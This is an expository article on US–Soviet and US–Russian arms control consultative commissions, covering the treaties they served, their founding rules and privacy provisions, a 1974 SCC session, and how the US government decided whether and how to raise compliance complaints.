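# Bilateral consultative commissions in US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control, and their use for AI agreements

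## The treaties and the four commissions

In arms control, a consultative commission is a standing body in which the governments that signed a treaty meet privately to discuss how it is working, and where either can raise a concern that the other may be violating it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first in December 1972. The last, between the United States and Russia, ended in February 2026 with the treaty it served. Four commissions handled the main nuclear treaties of those years. They usually met in Geneva, and much of their record is still secret.

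### What the treaties limited

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, together called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptor launchers each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and soon closed it as not worth the cost. The treaty banned nationwide defences, along with interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It had no end date. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, it took effect on 3 October 1972, and President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal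 on 13 December 2001. The United States left six months later.

The Interim Agreement, the other half of SALT I, limited offensive weapons by freezing the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The freeze preserved unequal totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) gives 1,618 ICBM launchers for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. Congress reacted by requiring equal limits in any future agreement. The Interim Agreement expired after five years, in October 1977, but both governments kept observing it while they negotiated a replacement.

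That replacement was SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the start of 1981, with lower limits within that total for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and it never came into force. Both sides still formally kept to its main limits until 1986, according to Raymond Garthoff's *SALT Treaties*.

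The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and it came into force the following June. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could send inspectors to the other's missile sites, which the SALT agreements had not allowed. Inspections stopped in 2001, but the ban continued until 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

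The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, required cuts to long-range forces, which earlier treaties had only capped. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Five months later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving weapons covered by the treaty in four new states, and START I did not come into force until December 1994. It expired in December 2009.

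Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the next treaty, New START, in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in full in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended data exchanges and consultations for the treaty's last three years but promised to stay within the numerical limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

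### Counting what a satellite can see

A limit on launchers is of little use to a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying. In the 1970s the two sides had no right to inspect each other's bases, so they relied on what the treaties call "national technical means of verification", which are each state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes the phrase as a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites, and those satellites did most of the monitoring. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), in a study for the Aerospace Corporation, list several kinds: some photograph the ground or image it by radar, some pick up electronic signals that give clues to a missile's performance, and some detect the heat of a launch. Sensors on land, on aircraft and under water can also count as national technical means.

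Neither the treaties nor the negotiating records define the term. Gleason and Riesbeck explain that both governments wanted it vague to protect their intelligence, to leave room for new technology, and to discourage cheating, since a state that does not know what its rival can see has more reason to comply. Satellite reconnaissance was also politically awkward. In 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed at the United Nations that gathering intelligence over foreign territory by satellite be declared incompatible with humanity's aims in space. The United States did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978. American officials first raised compliance questions in the new commission early in 1975, so for about three years their questions rested partly on images from satellites that their government had not acknowledged.

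The treaties did explicitly prohibit each side from interfering with the other's sensors and from deliberately hiding things from them in ways that impeded verification. Both prohibitions date from 1972 and passed with little change into every later treaty described above.

The negotiators also counted launchers rather than missiles because they depended on satellites to check compliance. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner on the first commission from 1973 to 1976, explained the history to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in a secret hearing, which the committee published with deletions as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In 1964 the United States had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers themselves. Moscow rejected it, ostensibly because checking it would have required extensive inspections on Soviet soil, though Graybeal thought Soviet inferiority in weapons was probably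 another main reason. From about 1966 American planners switched to launchers, which their sensors could monitor more readily. An ICBM can be stored in a warehouse or moved under a tarpaulin, whereas its silo is a large, fixed hole in the ground that takes months to dig.

Counting launchers was convenient, but it left out spare missiles in storage and the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had tested missiles with several separately aimed warheads before the talks opened, and SALT I did not restrict them. Garthoff concludes that the resulting growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of the limits on launchers.

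Satellites have a further weakness that matters more for the commissions. A photograph can show that an object exists, how big it is and where it stands, but analysts usually have to infer its purpose. In the 1970s American analysts saw new silos going up at Soviet missile fields, which might have been extra launchers or, as Moscow maintained, underground launch control posts. Soviet analysts saw shelters over American silos for the Minuteman ICBM and could not see what was going on beneath them. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, were harder still to judge, since one radar may be able to warn of an attack, track satellites or help guide interceptors. The ABM Treaty dealt with early-warning radars partly by requiring future ones to stand on a country's borders and face outwards (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). Analysts could check a radar's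 position by satellite, but the rule did not remove disputes over purpose, because a government could say that a radar in the wrong place was not for early warning, as the Soviet Union later did about one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

Some of the doubt came from the treaty texts, which were sometimes vague on purpose. The ABM Treaty forbade testing other equipment, such as air-defence radars, "in an ABM mode". Graybeal told the senators that defining that phrase with numbers could have invited the other side to design around them, and that general language often left more room to challenge suspicious activity. He was probably right about the incentive, but under general language two governments can look at the same test and each sincerely believe that it has read the rule correctly.

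This is why practitioners separate monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as the number of silos or whether a radar was switched on during a missile test. Verification means judging what that evidence shows under the treaty. In the American system Graybeal described, the intelligence agencies did the monitoring, and policy officials decided whether an activity was a violation and what to do about it. Verification is partly political even when everyone is honest. Graybeal pointed out that "adequate" verification depends on what a person thinks it takes to deter an attack; someone who believes a small arsenal is enough will accept more uncertainty about the other side's. He also warned that the CIA would lose its credibility as a monitor if people came to see it as for or against the treaties.

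### What a commission can and cannot do

A consultative commission lets two governments discuss something one of them has observed before that government decides whether it is a violation. The first, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), had a mandate to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Because the mandate covered ambiguous situations, a government could ask about a puzzling silo without alleging a breach.

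The SCC consisted of two delegations, each under a commissioner who took instructions from his own capital, with no neutral chair to break a tie. Neither the SCC nor the later commissions could establish facts for themselves, rule on who was right or punish anyone. Discussions led to an agreed text or a change of conduct only if both governments chose it. A court, by contrast, issues a judgment that binds the loser. An inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, sends its own staff and reports what they find.

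Under the later treaties, on-site inspectors worked for the two governments rather than the commissions, and the governments took the disputes that followed to the commission. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that, by February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections under that treaty and held 19 meetings of its commission. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that such disagreements are inevitable because even a detailed text will sometimes be unclear on a technical point. The same article calls the commission a "dispute resolution mechanism", though it can resolve a dispute only when both parties agree.

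The SCC also did work unrelated to complaints. Robert Buchheim, who held the American seat in 1979, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the commission had written the procedures for dismantling surplus launchers and carried out the first five-year review of the ABM Treaty. The two sides also used its sessions to notify each other of what they had dismantled. Routine work like this gives a commission a reason to keep meeting when neither side has a complaint, so its members already know each other when one arises.

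The table lists the four commissions. "Bilateral" is a loose description, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part in the first three after the Soviet collapse. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, a short agreement on warhead numbers, also had an implementation commission, but the treaty had no verification rules of its own and the commission had few disputes to settle.

| Commission | Treaty | Years active | Members | Best known for |
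|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement; SALT II would have used it too | 1972–2002 | United States and Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
| Special Verification Commission (SVC) | INF Treaty | 1988–2019, with long gaps | United States and Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Russia's 9M729 cruise missile |
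| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) | START I | 1991–2009 | United States and Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Carrying on with five members after the Soviet Union dissolved |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) | New START | 2011–2026, with no session after Russia called off the one due in November 2022 | United States and Russia | Russia's refusal to attend |

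Graybeal told the senators in 1979 that the SCC had proved an effective forum for raising, discussing and resolving complaints. He had led the American side of it, and the Senate was considering a treaty that would greatly expand its work, so his verdict needs checking against the cases. In 2022 Russia stayed away from a commission with much the same powers, and the United States had no way to make it attend. To learn when private discussion settles a complaint and when it fails, we have to examine the record between those dates.

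## Founding a commission: mandate, members and rules

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that they needed a commission long before they agreed how it should work. American negotiators proposed a standing body for compliance and implementation during the first SALT talks, in November and December 1969, and the Soviet side accepted, according to a 1979 State Department report that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reprinted. Three short texts then set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The ABM Treaty of May 1972 listed its tasks. A Memorandum of Understanding formally established it on 21 December 1972. Nine Regulations set its procedure. The commissioners signed them on 30 May 1973, the day the first session opened. The two governments published all three texts, unlike most of what the commission later produced.

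### Seven tasks and no verdicts

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, whose full title is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), lists seven things that the two countries were to do in the commission:

1. consider questions about compliance, and related situations that might be ambiguous;
2. volunteer any information that either thought necessary to give confidence in compliance;
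3. consider cases of unintended interference with national technical means;
4. consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty;
5. agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM equipment;
6. consider ways to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
7. consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Five of the seven tasks required the parties only to "consider" something. The second was voluntary, so a government that received a question had no duty under this article to hand over any particular photograph or figure. Only the fifth required an agreement, and it produced the commission's first results. Under the sixth, the commission could discuss amendments but not make them, because Article XIV required any amendment to be ratified in the same way as the treaty.

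The Memorandum made the SCC responsible for the two SALT I agreements and for a 1971 accord on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. In 1975 and 1976, the SCC negotiated a protocol to speed up the urgent notifications that the 1971 accord required. SALT II would have required the commissioners to keep an agreed count of each side's weapons, update it at every regular session, and work out criteria for deciding which future aircraft were "heavy bombers". Graybeal told the senators that those criteria had already caused difficulty inside the US government, before anyone had presented them to the Soviets.

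The commission had no judicial power, even over withdrawal. As Everard points out in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, it could not decide whether a dispute affected a country's "supreme interests", the ground on which either party could leave the ABM Treaty. Each government decided that for itself and could withdraw by giving six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. Within the commission, the same representative could make a complaint on one subject and answer one on the next. The treaty gave a dissatisfied government only two options, more discussion or withdrawal, although it could also complain through its ambassador or in public.

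### Two sessions a year and nine rules

The Memorandum required at least two sessions a year, on dates the commissioners agreed on. It also required an extra session "as soon as possible" after reasonable notice, which nobody defined, whenever either commissioner asked for one. The United States used the right to request a session to raise its first compliance questions, and Graybeal recalled that the Soviets agreed without serious problems. Because two sessions a year were guaranteed, a government did not need a grievance to get a meeting, and asking for one did not have to signal a crisis.

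The Regulations fit on a page. Under the second, the commissioners took turns chairing meetings. The chair opened and closed the discussion but had no formal control of the agenda. Under the third, commissioners were to tell each other in advance, "when possible", what they meant to raise, but they could raise anything within the commission's competence without warning. In practice both sides gave notice. Surprise would have gained them little, since a commissioner who heard a new question could usually only refer it to his government and wait for an answer.

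The fourth rule allowed the two sides to exchange written or spoken messages through diplomatic channels between sessions. With only two regular sessions a year, a question might otherwise have waited months. The fifth and sixth let each side bring whatever experts it wanted and let the commission set up working groups, which did much of the drafting. The seventh provided for written records in English and Russian, with both versions equally authentic. Only the eighth, on privacy, caused trouble. The ninth made each side pay its own costs. By September 1979 the two sides had held fifteen sessions without amending any of the rules.

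Even these modest rules took hard bargaining. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), a declassified American record of a conversation in Geneva, describes forty minutes of it, three days before the two governments signed the Memorandum. Graybeal and a Soviet negotiator, V. V. Smolin, disagreed over how to label the draft Regulations. The Americans wanted to mark the document "Joint Draft Text" and add a footnote saying that the delegations had agreed it "ad referendum", meaning subject to approval at home. Smolin thought the title already made the draft's status clear. He offered to accept Paragraph 8 (the privacy rule in the final version) if the Americans dropped the labels. Graybeal replied that his instructions left him no latitude, and both men went back to consult their delegations.

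In the same conversation they discussed how their ambassadors in Bern should approach the Swiss government, since the commission was to meet in Switzerland. The Memorandum named Geneva as the commission's seat and allowed meetings elsewhere by agreement. All meetings held by 1979 took place in Geneva.

### The people and their instructions

Gerard Smith, who led the American side in SALT I, had pictured a commission led by civilians, with four or five people on each side, according to Everard. The final text required each government to appoint a commissioner and a deputy, and let it decide on the rest of its staff. Each side added an executive secretary, who handled much of the daily communication, and a deputy executive secretary.

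In the 1970s the American commissioners were civilians with serving generals or admirals as deputies, while the Soviet commissioners were generals with deputies from the foreign ministry. Graybeal had worked on foreign missiles at the CIA for fourteen years before moving to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US government body then responsible for arms control negotiations. His successor, Robert Buchheim, was commissioner from 1977 to 1981. General G. I. Ustinov led the Soviet delegation from 1973 to 1979, with the diplomat Viktor Karpov as his first deputy. General Viktor Starodubov succeeded Ustinov. Everard reports that the Soviet commissioners and their military staff had more influence in the talks than the diplomats did. The American pattern changed in 1981, when General Richard Ellis, a former head of Strategic Air Command, became commissioner.

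The American advisers came from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the arms control agency and the intelligence services. One of them, a senior intelligence officer representing the director of the CIA, advised the commissioner on protecting sources and methods. After a review by the agencies in Washington, the president decided which complaints the commissioner would raise.

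Everard describes a Soviet delegation with very little freedom. Officials from several agencies in Moscow decided its positions by consensus and wrote its statements in advance. The delegates reported American arguments to Moscow and delivered the replies, but they could not discuss anything outside their directives. On this account, the Soviet side used the commission more to pass messages than to negotiate.

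Americans worked under tight control as well. The National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974), a declassified presidential directive, told Graybeal which points to press, which he could give up, and when to stop and "seek instructions". If the Soviets refused to give notice before sinking old submarines in international waters, he could drop that proposed method of disposal. On another proposal, he was to keep trying for several weeks and then ask Washington what to do. The directive is dated 18 April, sixteen days after the session opened. Until then Graybeal had no instructions, and two aides to Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, warned him that this was "something of an embarrassment" because the Soviets were ready to discuss substance. American instructions probably differed from Soviet ones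 mainly in having more fallback positions.

The two sides also had different ideas of what the commission was for. Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet arms control specialist whom Everard cites, considered misunderstandings over technical detail a normal part of applying such treaties, and valued a private place to deal with them before they became political. The American commissioners wanted this too, but they also wanted a broader role for the commission. Buchheim pointed the senators to the Article XIII tasks concerning the strategic situation and future limits, and described the SCC as a permanent arrangement for continuing exchanges on strategic arms. Graybeal suggested that it could negotiate amendments to existing agreements, or take on urgent bilateral business if the next round of SALT stalled. He also wanted the US commissioner to advise the treaty negotiators on language that was likely to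 cause disputes, partly to stop them from leaving hard problems "to be worked out in the SCC". The mandate was wide enough for all this, but Buchheim told the committee that the commission spent the overwhelming share of its time on implementation and only a small fraction on compliance questions.

### A session in the spring of 1974

The declassified minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) show that routine work in unusual detail. They cover meetings in June 1974, near the end of the third session, which had opened on 2 April. They are an American record, drafted by a member of the US delegation and approved by Graybeal. The session dealt mainly with two sets of procedures for dismantling weapons, one for offensive missiles and submarines and one for ABM equipment. These procedures would let each country judge by satellite whether the other had really put an old launcher out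 of use. For example, one required each side to leave a dismantled missile silo open for six months before filling it with earth.

On 5 June eight Americans and six Soviets, including interpreters, met at the Soviet mission for fifteen minutes before lunch. Meetings usually alternated between the two countries' missions, and by custom the visiting commissioner spoke first, so Ustinov opened the meeting and gave Graybeal the floor. They exchanged English and Russian versions of both texts and agreed to send them to their capitals for review. One paragraph, on where each side could dismantle old submarines, was still unsettled. The Soviet draft mentioned only designated areas, while the Americans wanted the work done at major shipyards within those areas. A known shipyard is easier to watch from space than a stretch of coast.

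Twelve days later Graybeal called a short-notice meeting at the US mission. He asked to speak first, contrary to custom, and read a prepared statement. The US government wanted the commissioners to initial the documents in Geneva, by the following day if possible, so that the two governments could sign them at the coming summit in Moscow. Ustinov answered that he was expecting instructions "from hour to hour" and could say no more.

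At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June, Karpov telephoned Graybeal. At eleven the Americans were at the Soviet mission, where Ustinov read out Moscow's wording for the missing paragraph. It limited the work to submarine building and repair yards on named coasts of each country. Graybeal accepted it on the spot after adding two words, and stated for the record that the US Atlantic coast included the Gulf coast. At 1:45 a.m. their staffs began checking the English text against the Russian. The commissioners then initialled the documents and closed the session.

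Graybeal and Ustinov waited about two weeks for their capitals to change position on the larger question, and could then settle small points of wording themselves within minutes. The National Security Council's directive also shows what the Americans had wanted. The final text included the definition of a modern submarine missile that Graybeal had orders to seek, and a ban on using dismantled sites to store, support or launch ICBMs. It did not include advance notice of replacement submarines, on which the Joint Chiefs had insisted. Instead, each side would report at the start of regular sessions on replacement submarines that had already begun sea trials.

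Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed both sets of procedures in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Graybeal later told the Senate committee that the procedures were as binding on the two countries as any other international agreement. The administration had sent them to Congress for information but had not sought the Senate's consent, because they created no new limits on weapons. The commission could also amend them, so in effect a small delegation could write binding technical rules, provided that both governments approved every line.

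### What the privacy rule forbade

Outsiders learned almost nothing of this. The press release for the last night of the session reported a one-hour meeting on 18 June and a two-hour meeting on 19 June. It omitted the times because Graybeal wanted to avoid speculation about why the commissioners were meeting in the middle of the night. It also did not mention the procedures. The two sides normally agreed on the substance of one announcement when a session opened and another when it closed, and otherwise told reporters only the date and place of each meeting.

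The basis for this silence was Regulation 8, which required the commission to hold its proceedings in private and barred it from publishing them "except with the express consent of both Commissioners". At the 1979 hearing Senator Frank Church, who chaired the committee, took this to mean that nothing could be released unless both sides agreed. Graybeal disagreed. He said it had been "made clear" during the negotiation of this "very controversial" paragraph that neither commissioner would have a veto over the US government. If Washington decided that publication was in its interest, he said, it could release the commission's results, activities or even proceedings. He added that no issue had yet tested this.

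The wording partly supports him, since it restrains the commission and does not mention the governments. But his argument depended on the negotiating history, which he was describing from memory, and the Soviet side seems to have read the rule more strictly. Graybeal's own list of Soviet compliance complaints to the SCC includes one about the privacy of its proceedings, so Moscow presumably believed that the United States owed it privacy.

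American practice fell between the two readings. The administration gave six congressional committees a record of any understanding reached in the SCC, and in July 1979 the State Department published summaries of the compliance questions that each side had raised. It did not publish the agreed texts. Ustinov had asked in his closing speech in 1974 that the dismantling procedures stay confidential, and Graybeal was instructed to say, if asked, that the United States had no plans to release them. They were still secret in 1979, at Soviet request. In August 1991 the United States proposed declassifying five SCC agreements, among them the 1974 procedures for ABM equipment, and Russia later agreed. Buchheim credited the privacy rule with making the exchanges candid, though he accepted that it conflicted with an American preference for openness. Whatever the privacy rule's strict legal force, binding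 rules stayed secret for well over a decade because both governments were content with that.

### How later treaties rewrote the rules

The next three treaties kept the basic design of two delegations and no judge. The SVC had the shortest founding article, Article XIII of the INF Treaty, which Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) quotes. It obliged the parties to meet, if either asked, to "resolve" compliance questions and agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The article gave the SVC no extra powers, although "resolve" sounds stronger than the SCC's "consider". The two governments left the SVC's working procedures to a separate memorandum.

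START I's protocol on the JCIC was far more detailed than the SCC's Memorandum, and it set specific time limits where the Memorandum had referred only to reasonable notice. A party that received a request for a session had 14 days to respond, and both the request and the response had to list the questions that each side meant to raise. If one party had an urgent concern about the other's compliance, it could call a special session. The other party then had seven days to accept the proposed date or offer another, no more than ten days later. A special session could last no longer than 30 days. The requesting party could also propose a way to settle the matter, such as a visit to the site in question, and if the two sides agreed on one, they could skip the session.

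Under the protocol, the JCIC could take up a late question during the current session only if the parties agreed, whereas an SCC commissioner could raise a new subject at any meeting. This protected delegations from having to respond without preparation, but it also let a party put off an awkward subject until the next session. Sessions could go ahead without the commissioners or their deputies, under another head of delegation. Messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent communication offices in the two capitals. The parties applied the commission's rules provisionally for 12 months from the day they signed the treaty, and could extend that period, so the JCIC could start work before ratification.

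After the Soviet Union broke up, the parties added rules allowing Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia or Ukraine to authorise one of the others to speak for it (U.S. State Department, *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*).

| Commission | Who can call a session | Deadlines | Who attends | Confidentiality | Power over technical rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
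| SCC | Either commissioner; at least two sessions a year in any case | "Reasonable notice", with no number of days | A commissioner, a deputy and staff from each side | Proceedings private unless both commissioners consent to publication | Can write and amend dismantling procedures; treaty amendments need ratification |
| SVC | Either party | None in the treaty article | Left to a separate memorandum | Left to a separate memorandum | Can agree measures to improve the treaty's viability and effectiveness |
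| JCIC | Either party | Reply within 14 days, or 7 for a special session, which lasts at most 30 days | Commissioners, deputies, alternates, members, advisers and experts | Work confidential; agreed documents open unless the commission decides otherwise | Can change its own protocol if substantive rights and obligations stay the same |
| BCC | Either party; normally at least two sessions a year | A time limit for meeting once a party asks | A delegation from each party | Discussions private; many agreed texts published | Can change the treaty's Protocol and annexes if substantive rights and obligations stay the same |

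Privacy changed the most. The SCC habitually kept even its results secret, and in 1974 the two governments would not tell the press that a document recording an agreement existed. In the JCIC the discussions were confidential, but any document recording an agreement was open unless the commission decided otherwise. This openness continued under New START. The State Department posted on its website the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Bilateral Consultative Commission Agreement Number 3* (2012), which deals with how a party could acquire the equipment for playing back telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. A published photograph, *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013), shows the heads of delegation, John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signing a decision on how many launches that year's exchange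 of telemetry would cover.

The later treaties also specified how far a commission could change the rules. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, explains that the BCC could amend New START's Protocol, the technical document attached to the treaty, but could not change substantive rights or obligations. This let the two governments correct an inspection procedure or a data format without going back to their legislatures. Whether a change was technical or substantive was still a matter of judgement, and both parties had to agree on it in the commission.

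Deadlines were a real improvement on "reasonable notice", because they make it plain when a government is stalling.

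## Deciding whether to raise a complaint

These rules applied only once a government decided to raise a question. In Washington in the 1970s, the president made that decision, but several layers of officials examined a suspicion before it reached him. The fullest description of their work is in Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum covering a paper that the Defense Department had written for Congress. President Gerald Ford noted that the paper "may answer responsible critics", and it reads as a defence of the system as well as an account of it.

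### From intelligence to the president

Small groups from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff followed the intelligence on Soviet compliance. Each agency let only a few of its policy officials see it. When analysts thought a finding might bear on the treaties, they passed it to a working group on compliance, which dated from early 1973. The group decided whether the finding raised a treaty question. If the matter was minor and the members agreed, their report could go straight to the Council staff for the president's decision. Important or disputed matters went to the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials that was older than the SALT talks, and then to the National Security Council or directly to the president. Under Carter, the Special Coordination Committee took over the panel's role, with its own working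 group, and the route stayed much the same.

Further analysis sometimes suggested an innocent explanation for a suspected violation. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected several unusual events over the Soviet Union. Officials considered whether Soviet lasers were interfering with the satellite, which would have violated both SALT I agreements. Analysts concluded that the satellite had probably detected large fires at breaks in natural gas pipelines. If the United States had complained immediately, it would probably have wrongly accused Moscow of attacking the satellite.

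The analysts did not always agree. State Department official Seymour Weiss reported one case in *SALT Verification Panel Meeting* (1973). The CIA told the panel that the Soviet Union would have to modify its silos to take its new missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not fully agree, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was preparing a memorandum to say so.

The president's decision may have been a formality on lesser business. According to the 1974 directive to Graybeal on dismantling, the president had approved it, but in the memoranda behind it, also in the National Security Council file, staff asked only for Kissinger's signature and added that Schlesinger probably did not know about the issues. Complaints got more attention. The minutes in Kissinger's *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1975), declassified with deletions, show that Ford spent nearly an hour with his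 senior advisers on four complaints that the United States had just raised. They looked at photographs, including one of a bent rubber dummy of a Soviet submarine, which Kissinger said violated nothing he knew of.

They also discussed Senator Henry Jackson, who was holding hearings on Soviet compliance. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok the previous November, and Kissinger's briefing paper warned Ford not to give Jackson anything he could use against it. In 1979 Senator John Glenn told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that he expected this kind of pressure to silence complaints, because a president who had spent so much effort selling SALT II would be unlikely to raise major violations soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an administration that valued the treaty would want to clear up doubts before they undermined it. The 1975 papers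 partly support both men. Ford's officials had raised the complaints but were anxious that nobody call them violations.

Outsiders know much less about how Moscow chose its complaints. Everard describes a committee of officials, but most of the other evidence is American inference. Graybeal recalled that Ustinov preferred to handle the most sensitive questions in very small meetings. Ustinov hinted that these questions went to "the highest level", which Graybeal took to mean Brezhnev and the Politburo. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer at the same hearing, thought that one small group in Moscow decided both weapons programmes and arms control positions. If he was right, American questions reached people who could stop the activity, though they had probably also approved it.

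### What to raise, and when

Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether officials had any written criteria for choosing complaints. Buchheim said it was common sense that a complaint should relate to the terms of an existing agreement, and should not be trivial, endanger intelligence sources, or take more intelligence effort than the subject was worth. He said the process was otherwise ad hoc and probably should be.

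Graybeal advised raising a question "as soon as we have our facts straight". He argued that delay increases suspicion and could encourage the other side to test American will and intelligence further. The Defense Department paper gives a related reason for acting early. According to the paper, the new Soviet silos and concealment practices broke no specific rule but could have become substantial threats if nobody had challenged them.

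Graybeal's rule is hard to apply because analysts can nearly always learn more by waiting, so it is difficult to decide when the facts are straight. An episode from 1975 shows why they might want to wait. The Soviet Union was allowed to put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines if it dismantled older launchers in exchange. American intelligence expected it to report six launchers above that number at the next SCC session. It reported 23, and the analysts then confirmed that figure. The Soviets had also begun dismantling 34 old launchers, so they were within the rules. An American commissioner who had complained before the session would have cited the wrong number, alleged a violation that had not occurred, and shown the Soviets how many launchers his analysts had missed.

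Waiting could also cause problems. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19, a missile much larger than its predecessor, the SS-11, in April 1973. The United States did not raise the matter in the SCC until early 1975, after deployment had started. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that analysts had needed time to measure the missile's volume. Graybeal added that officials had also been debating how to approach the subject, so the need for better evidence only partly explained the delay. The United States responded faster when a new radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula in October 1975. The American commissioner asked about it on 8 December.

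Critics sometimes exaggerated the delays. Senator Gordon Humphrey complained that the government had taken three years to question the launch-control silos. Everard replies that the government raised the issue within about six months of detecting the additional construction that caused the concern.

### How much to reveal

A complaint that gives a place, a date and a measurement is hard to answer with a general denial, but it may also reveal which sensor detected the activity and how well that sensor works. If the United States asked about one site and ignored a similar one nearby, Soviet officials could guess that the Americans had not seen the second. Graybeal warned that the Soviets might use the SCC to find out how well American intelligence was doing. He wanted to leave them unsure, because he considered their uncertainty one of the best deterrents to cheating.

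Graybeal expected the worst trouble over telemetry. SALT II would forbid each side to conceal test data in ways that impeded verification. But to complain about missing data, the United States might have to say which measurements it needed. That disclosure, which Graybeal called a "slippery slope", would tell the Soviets which channels American stations could read, and so which ones to hide.

The usual compromise was to state a suspicion but withhold the evidence. When the United States raised the SA-5 air-defence radar in February 1975, it said only that information indicated the radar might have been tracking ballistic missiles, and asked the Soviets to clarify. Graybeal later cited this case as proof that the commission could discuss a sensitive subject without exposing sources and methods.

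He also told the senators that he knew of no case in which protecting sources and methods had "precluded" the United States from raising, explaining and defending a complaint. He added that if national security were at stake, the president could always show the photographs, as Kennedy had done in the Cuban missile crisis.

Graybeal's claim covered only complaints that secrecy had blocked altogether, and he accepted that secrecy largely determined how the government framed the rest. He also acknowledged that the United States had delayed its complaint about the SA-5 for what he considered "good and sufficient reasons". The published transcript omits a passage shortly afterwards, so readers cannot tell whether officials were waiting for better evidence or protecting a source. According to the paper in Connor, American sensors had picked up a signal resembling the SA-5 radar's several times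 in 1973, and by April 1974 analysts had linked it to missile flights.

Buchheim's answer to Muskie also weakens the claim, since he named danger to sources as a reason not to raise something. If the working group applied that test, it may have dropped some complaints without the commissioner's knowledge. Congress could not easily check, because the Senate's intelligence committee received monitoring reports but not the minutes of the interagency group. Graybeal was testifying from memory about a commission he had led, after a long career at the CIA, and he had reason to think well of both. The eight complaints that the United States raised do not show whether secrecy kept it from raising others.

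The Defense Department paper is more candid about one drawback of secrecy. It denies that restricting the intelligence to a few officials delayed any complaint, but admits that it may have looked that way. Rumours and faulty allegations spread because there was no public account of the facts, and the paper calls the policy "somewhat self-defeating" in that respect.

### Commission or back channel

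The president also chose whether to raise a complaint in the SCC, in an ordinary diplomatic note, at a summit or through the "back channel", Kissinger's private line to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, which the State Department's official history documents. Nixon raised the launch-control silos with Brezhnev in Washington in June 1973, and Ford sent the question to the SCC a year and a half later. The Soviets also used several channels. They complained about the shelters over Minuteman silos through diplomats in 1973, then through Brezhnev at Vladivostok and Ustinov in the SCC in January 1975.

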